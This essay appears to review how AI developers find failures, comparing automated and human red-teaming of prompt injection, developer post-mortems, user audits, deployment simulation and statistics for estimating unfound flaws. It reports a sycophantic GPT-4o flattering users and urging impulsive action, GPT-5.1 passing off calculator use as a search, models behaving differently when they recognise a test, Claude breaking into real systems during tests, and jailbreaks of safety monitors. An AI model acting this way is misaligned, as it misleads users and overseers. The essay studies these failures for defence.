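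Differences in the rules could still account for much of the change in who won, because the side that could respond to the target's behaviour won both times. In 2024, only people could hold conversations. In 2026, GPT-Red could practise on the target, while most of the human attacks had probably been written for something else.

The type of attack also differed. Li and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which succeed when a model gives a harmful answer, while OpenAI's scenarios involve indirect prompt injection, which usually succeeds when an agent takes a specified action. Actions are easier to check automatically, which helps an automated attacker learn. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations, which people used when they beat automated attacks in 2024. Its success in 2026 therefore doesn't overturn the earlier result on jailbreaks.

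The 'winner' can change depending only on how people's results are pooled. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people beat the automated search by 31 percentage points if a scenario counts as broken when anyone broke it. They roughly tie with the search if only the best individual's results count. They lose badly if the measure is a typical submission, because the share of submissions that succeeded ranged from almost none to 44%, depending on the model and the defence. An average also describes a crowd poorly when a few people account for most of the activity. In the contest whose scenarios OpenAI reused, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

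The four results therefore don't form a single trend. Automated attackers have become much stronger, and the best of them probably beat most people at prompt injection. But the change from a 65-point loss to a 71-point win greatly overstates the improvement. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give today's best automated attacker and a team of paid experts the same new target, feedback and number of hours, and let both hold conversations.

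### What people would add, and what nobody was looking for

A developer that already has a strong automated attacker needs to know what people would find that its attacker misses, not which finds more overall. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, people broke all nine of the scenarios that the search had missed, so testing with people would have been valuable even if the search had outperformed every individual. OpenAI's headline figures don't show how many of the scenarios GPT-Red missed were broken by people. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the scenarios, and an average human success rate of 13% is compatible with people having broken all of those or none.

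Success rates also don't show whether an attacker has found a new method. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced, only a wide variety of known ones. In the contest that supplied OpenAI's scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues sorted people's attempts into 27 strategies. Imitating the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, and GPT-Red also learned to do this. People and machines may therefore have used much the same methods, with the machines applying them more persistently and adapting them better to each target.

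All four studies also measured success only on goals set in advance, so none shows whether people or machines are better at noticing new kinds of failure.

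## Which failures come to light only when ordinary users have the system?

Ordinary people use a system in far more ways than its tests cover, so they run into problems that no test measured, even without looking for them. Most of these problems are not vulnerabilities, but a single one can reach millions of people.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published post-mortems, which are detailed accounts of what went wrong, after users met failures that internal tests had missed.

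### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

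OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the updated model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. The only warning came from some of the staff who had spent time talking to the model, who said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the test results ahead of these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

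OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The A/B test result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that ordinary users will catch what staff miss, because its participants were ordinary users. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users may well rate a flattering answer highly when they receive it, before any harm from acting on it occurs. OpenAI had also started using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings therefore probably helped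 cause the failure and then made it look like an improvement.

The case also supports manual testing inside the company, since a few employees sensed the problem before any outsider complained. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the conclusion it reached on Sunday came from users' complaints and how much from its own monitoring.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. One of its main lessons was that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year before, a change its tests had not kept up with.

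### Three faults in Claude's servers

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes two more faults that followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from a flaw in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for its chips, and could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

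On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. It deployed its main fixes between September 2 and 12, and on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared, it marked the incident as resolved in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

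Internal tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The tests were also too noisy. If misrouted requests scored 20 percentage points lower than normal ones, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the average score would fall by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions that Claude usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, which would hide that drop. Anthropic was also not running its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened.

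The complaints were hard to use as well. A user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Each fault had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. The compiler fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools on. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers could learn from a complaint on social media that something was wrong, but they had little to reproduce.

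User reports still helped find where the faults had spread. After Anthropic removed the code that triggered the compiler fault from Claude Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same fault, and removed the code there too. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as a precaution.

The company has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to continuously test the quality of the live system and to build tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy.

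### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code began complaining again in March 2026. Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared on April 23 and traced the problems to three changes to the product. The underlying models had not changed.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
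| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug that repeated it on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic says it could immediately rule out its servers as the cause. The monitoring it promised in 2025 may have helped. But at first, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced what users described. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used.

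Internal testing failed in a different way each time. For the first change, the tests correctly showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which Anthropic judged a good tradeoff. Users disagreed and complained, but most of them kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change. That is weak evidence that they were happy with it, because people often leave defaults alone.

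The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most sessions, and an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Users had separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, because deleting the reasoning made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Even with these clues, engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

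Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review might therefore catch a similar bug today, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after this bug reached users.

The third change, an instruction in the system prompt, went through several weeks of internal testing with no drop in scores. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. An automated test could have found this failure before release.

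Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that the many complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems". Anthropic says it could identify and fix the faults because people used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. It now plans to have more staff use the same version as the public, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually.

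### How users investigate a failure together

All three post-mortems are written from the developer's point of view. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied what users do. They collected 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated harmful behaviour by an algorithm during normal use, and examined four in detail. They describe four phases, which don't always come in order: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests explanations for it, and sometimes gets it fixed.

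In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call to show that the call software had trouble recognising a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped the preview to show only the user, who was white. The user flipped the picture and got the same result. Others joined in, and one posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, the tester swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. People then tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs.

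Twitter said it had tested its cropping algorithm for bias before using it. After the users' tests attracted press coverage, the company promised to rely less on the algorithm and give people more control over their pictures.

Unlike contest entrants, these users chose the harm themselves, and they could respond to one another's results.

Who the users are also affects what they find. In the following cases, as in Gaikwad's experiment, outsiders contributed mainly by knowing where to look. A programmer discovered that Google Photos had labelled Black friends as "gorillas". A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who doesn't read Persian would have had no reason to suspect the translation error. Shen and colleagues also cite a team that spent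 many months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

Shen and colleagues found their cases through their own knowledge and by searching news and social media, so the study provides little evidence of how often users notice a failure but make no progress with it. Several of the "everyday users" were experts. Joy Buolamwini, who found that face-analysis software did not detect her own face, was a researcher who went on to test commercial systems formally. The cases show that everyday use exposes failures, but some of these people were much better equipped than most users to follow them up.

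Public attention is also a poor guide to which complaints are right. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They filed nearly 700 lawsuits but never proved it. On Booking.com, users showed that a hotel given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. Hardly anyone outside the site noticed, although the company eventually changed its ratings. Shen and colleagues suggest the difference may lie in how much people had at stake, or in Yelp having a discussion forum when Booking.com did not.

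Twitter's cropping algorithm had a similar history. In January 2019, 20 months before the outcry, a user pointed out that it had cropped out the heads of two women in a picture but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and little happened. A developer who waits for a complaint to spread may miss an early report of a serious problem.

### Failures that users don't report clearly, or at all

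Some complaints are accurate but too vague to act on. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

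The cause became clearer only with GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more of these creatures. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. In training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures for that personality, and the metaphors had spread to the model's other responses. The failure was trivial, but the investigation shows how the methods can be combined. Users noticed something odd, an employee guessed which words to look for, and a program counted them.

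Users also can't report failures they can't see. The victim of a concealed prompt injection, for example, wouldn't know to report it. Other failures are visible only by comparison. A man whose Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's could see the gap because they were married and filed joint tax returns. Someone who sees only their own limit can't tell whether it is unfair.

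### Automated analysis of live use

A developer can search conversations for failures that nobody reports, but these conversations contain private information. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to analyse them without staff reading each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, describes how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
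2. The tool groups similar descriptions.
3. It discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. It summarises each remaining group, and another model rates the summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Clio* (2024) that personal details could survive if several of these protections failed together. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

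This privacy protection makes rare failures harder to find. With a minimum of 50 conversations, step 3 would discard a group of 30 in which the model gave dangerous advice. A fault that affects every subject equally, like the misrouted requests, might not form a group if the descriptions record only what users wanted.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has used past conversations to look for failures before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last response, and has the new model write its own. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other AI models count known kinds to predict how common they will be. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on live traffic to check the predictions.

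OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in this ChatGPT traffic was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI mentions no user reports of it, and a user who got the right answer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

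OpenAI says its automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but it ran this test after the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Predictions of known kinds of misbehaviour were tested more broadly, across 20 categories. OpenAI's usual release tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons where the rate of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with seven for these prompts. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its advantage appeared mainly when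 behaviour had changed a lot, which is when developers most need a warning.

The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to the ways the simulated tools and software differed from the real ones.

Simulated conversations also look realistic to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests.

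In a sense, the users in these simulations supply the situations without reporting anything, and the developer's program searches for failures. The developer doesn't have to imagine every way people might use a model, but the method covers only uses that have already appeared. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

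Deployment simulation might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because real conversations include requests for personal advice, but only if the audit had treated excessive agreement as a failure. The simulation would probably have missed most of the faults in the two Anthropic post-mortems, because rewriting the last response in a conversation doesn't recreate conditions such as a request going to the wrong server or a session sitting idle for an hour. Finding those faults requires testing the finished product as it runs, or having people use it.

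Outside researchers could use a weaker version of the method to learn something about how a model will behave in ordinary use without seeing the developer's records, although much less than the developer can. Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in half.

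## How can a developer estimate what has not been found?

The rarest failures that OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure occur about once in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure that rare would still happen about 500 times a day. Several statistical methods can estimate what a search has missed, and ecologists and software testers have used some of them for decades.

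### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and treat 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, there could be anywhere from zero to 30,000 daily failures. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

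This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, the tests are independent, and the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the tests are 10,000 rewordings of the same 100 prompts, they may provide little more information than 100 tests would.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A clean test also wastes information, because it treats a prompt that would fail once in 1,000 tries the same as one that would never fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that a small test didn't produce. Their method has four steps:

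1. Collect a few hundred prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a line to them.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line describes how the worst prompt's elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. If that probability is 10^−x, the method assumes that x shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (x = 4) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries (x = 3), so x shrinks by a quarter. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an x of 2.25 and work about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 should work about 2% of the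 time.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared them with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

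Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In most of these errors, however, the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, so the difference would matter little for a single prompt.

Tiny probabilities matter when there are enough prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%.

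In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full responses and looked for a telltale keyword. In some cases, no prompt in the small sample produced the keyword more than half the time, but one in the larger sample did. A developer relying on the forecasts would have predicted 75% of these cases and missed the rest.

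The method can also help a developer choose between automated attackers. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the stronger attack. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often. When the two attackers' best results differed more than a hundredfold, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

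The forecasts assume that prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts when the model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the sample, whereas 100 million conversations is 100,000 times as many as a sample of 1,000 prompts. As with deployment simulation, someone also has to name the behaviour before forecasting it.

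### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If few animals in the second batch are marked, the population is probably large. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers began applying this idea to software inspections in 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

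Suppose a developer's staff find 40 flaws and outsiders find 25, with 10 flaws on both lists.

| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff found it | 10 | 30 |
| Staff missed it | 15 | Unknown |

The outsiders found 10 of the staff's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, their 25 finds imply a total of 100. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

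N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that each side found and m is the number they both found. Here it gives 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two sides together know of 55 flaws, so about 45 remain.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. A correction by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, lowers the estimate to 96. The usual 95% interval around that runs from about 60 to 130. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six versions in simulated two-person inspections and found that Chapman's worked best.

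The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and it underestimates the total when some are much easier than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team will find about 27 flaws, with about 17 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 44, when the real total is 200. The teams will have found about 37 flaws between them and may think they have nearly finished.

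Capture-recapture usually underestimates the faults remaining in software. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say this happens because inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two, but they judged the method partly by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting again, and a rough estimate can be good enough for that.

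The estimate is too high when the two sides look in different places. Suppose a system has 50 flaws in its coding tools and 50 in its advice. Staff find 60% of the coding flaws and 10% of the advice flaws, and outsiders do the reverse. Each side finds 35 flaws, but both find only about six of the same ones, so the formula gives a total of about 204 instead of 100. Comparing staff with the public could easily produce this error, because the reason for asking the public is that they look elsewhere.

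Failing to recognise a match has the same effect. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes mistake one animal for two. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), this creates "ghosts" that nobody catches again, which raises the estimate. In the example with 40 and 25 flaws, overlooking five of the ten matches would double the estimate to 200.

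Fixing flaws can also inflate the estimate. Ecologists release the animals they catch, but a developer that repairs a flaw removes it before anyone else can find it, which reduces the overlap between the two sides' findings. Having both sides search the same version of the system avoids this problem.

These errors can't be detected from the result itself. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlaps between three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. The true number was known, so Theodoro could check how often the 95% interval contained it. In one environment, the interval contained it about 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but only 40% of the time when records were matched by what the action did. In another test, where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that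 were already hardest to see, the share fell to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider than before. Jailbreak reports have no exact identifiers, so triage staff have to match them by what the jailbreaks do.

### The share of finds seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another estimate while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes. It needs only one search. If f₁ is the number of kinds of result that have appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test will show a new kind is about

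f₁ / n.

This is because any of the n tests could have come last. A test in that position would have shown something new only if no other test had shown the same thing, which is true of f₁/n of the tests.

Fuzzing teams need this estimate to decide when to stop, because each further flaw takes exponentially more computing power. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library and treated each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. AFL's own display made the search look more productive at the second check,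 because the latest new path had appeared 31 seconds earlier, compared with 18 minutes earlier at the first.

Repeated AI scans give similar data. The security company Snyk (2026) had Claude models scan the same code five times under identical conditions. The models reported 161 findings that were not on the company's reference list, and 80 of them appeared in only one scan. Each round of scans contributed an average of 16 findings that no other round did, so by the same reasoning, a sixth round would probably have added nearly as many. But some of these findings may be false alarms, and a random false alarm rarely appears twice, so it looks like a rare discovery. Automated red-teaming would have the same problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only about 60% of the automated judge's "vulnerable" verdicts were correct.

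Good and Turing's estimate assumes the search doesn't change. But AFL builds on what it finds, so its chance of reaching a particular error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. A tester might have to keep testing for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety the estimate already indicates. GPT-Red and contest entrants also learn from each attempt, so the estimates probably understate the risk that remains after their searches too.

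The estimate can also be far too high when discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input reaches a large new part of a program. The number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of about 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input did. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their median error was a fifth of the standard method's. A jailbreak that unlocks 50 forbidden subjects at once would cause the same problem, and counting attacks instead of subjects would largely solve it.

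*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, with 10,000 independent samples, the method's estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. The estimate is usually closer, but the guaranteed margin is too wide to help with a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

Böhme points out that these estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. An attacker model that writes only in English might stop finding new failures even though the ones Gaikwad found in Yoruba remained.

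### The records that developers would need to publish

The overlap method requires three counts, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists as the defects found only by one inspector, only by the other, and by both. Good and Turing's method requires a count of how often each distinct flaw was found. Both therefore require a list of distinct flaws that records everyone who found each one, including people whose reports the developer rejected as duplicates.

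Some of these records exist for ordinary software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a vulnerability rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses how often people rediscover flaws in Chromium and Firefox to estimate how hard those flaws are to find. It also compares the types of flaw that insiders and outsiders discover.

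AI developers rarely publish anything comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports through HackerOne and estimates how many hours people spent looking. Neither figure shows how many distinct flaws there were, or how many Anthropic's staff already knew about. The success counts from the indirect prompt injection contest, which rose in line with attempts, don't show the equivalent numbers either, and neither does OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people.

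A developer could publish this information without helping attackers. A table with a code for each flaw, its severity, and the date each group found it would be enough, with no description of any attack.

A developer can estimate the total number of bugs from crowd reports alone, without a second search for comparison. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats successive samples of testers' reports as separate catches. In its example, six samples contain 12 distinct bugs, and the method predicts a total of 24.

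### Can jailbreaks be counted?

All of these counts depend on deciding when two finds are the same, and jailbreaks don't divide naturally into separate kinds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks from bounties, expert red-teamers and published research. Nineteen of them disguise the text with a cipher, and some combine several strategies, so one jailbreak could belong to more than one kind.

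The estimate can change greatly depending on how finely the reports are sorted. If one analyst sorts 100 jailbreak reports into 60 narrow kinds, 45 of which appear once, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 45%. If another analyst sorts the same reports into ten broad kinds, only one of which appears once, the estimate is 1%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 categories and increased the estimated share of situations with too little data.

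Retraining may also change which flaws a model has. If identically trained models break on different jailbreaks, as the study of that name reports, a list of one version's flaws may be a poor guide to the next version's. The overlap between the flaws staff found in the old version and those outsiders found in the new one would then be of little use for estimating how many remain unfound.

Harmful actions by agents are easier to count because two teams can compare the scenarios in a fixed set that each one broke. But with a fixed set the total is already known, so they have nothing to estimate.

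A developer could group jailbreak reports in two ways, by the broad method of attack and by whether the same narrow fix stops them, and calculate the estimate for each grouping. If both estimates suggest that few flaws remain, that is some evidence that the search is nearly complete, at least for the kinds of attack it covered. If one estimate is 1% and the other is 45%, the result depends mostly on how the developer grouped the reports.

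## Can a developer's internal testing replace outside pressure?

Only the developer has the records needed to estimate what a search has missed, and it can choose whether to publish them, so outsiders do more than find flaws. They can also push a developer to repair a flaw and give customers and governments a reason to believe its safety claims. Internal testing might replace outsiders in one of these roles but not the others.

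### What staff can do that outsiders can't

A developer's staff can test a model before release, when its flaws have not yet harmed anyone. They can switch off safeguards one at a time to see how much each contributes. They can also turn what they find directly into training material, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks.

Staff can also search on an enormous scale. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's later search for similar incidents in about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models had done. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed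 those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to read all 481 million.

A developer can also look for attacks that nobody reports, whereas an outside researcher sees only their own conversations. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many separate requests.

Most of these advantages come from access, which a developer can share with outsiders if it chooses to.

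### Why staff may not be enough

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need reports from independent researchers as well as their own testing, and that the arrangements for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those in software security.

Outside testers are useful partly because the people who build a safeguard and the colleagues who test it may make the same assumptions. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI.

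Anthropic's staff, not METR, found that incident, but they might have overlooked it for longer if preparing material for an outside reviewer had not prompted them to look again. They then used internal tools to search 481 million transcripts, far more than a reviewer could have read, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, according to a security blog's post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

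Commercial incentives are another concern. A developer that finds a serious flaw a week before a launch can delay the product, rush out a fix, or release it anyway. If only staff know about the flaw, nobody outside can object to the choice. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o although some of its staff felt something was off. The case shows how easily a company can overrule a warning that nobody else has heard, though it doesn't establish a commercial motive, because OpenAI also had favourable test results.

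Developers also have commercial reasons to test thoroughly, because an embarrassing failure can lose them customers. But a company would have less reason to pay for good internal testing if outsiders could not discover and publicise its failures.

### Government testers with inside access

Two government institutes have tested OpenAI's systems with some of the advantages that its staff have. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of the work.

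In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards that prevent OpenAI's products from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks, and the institute then attacked them again.

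The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Its testers found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks. They also found faulty settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers.

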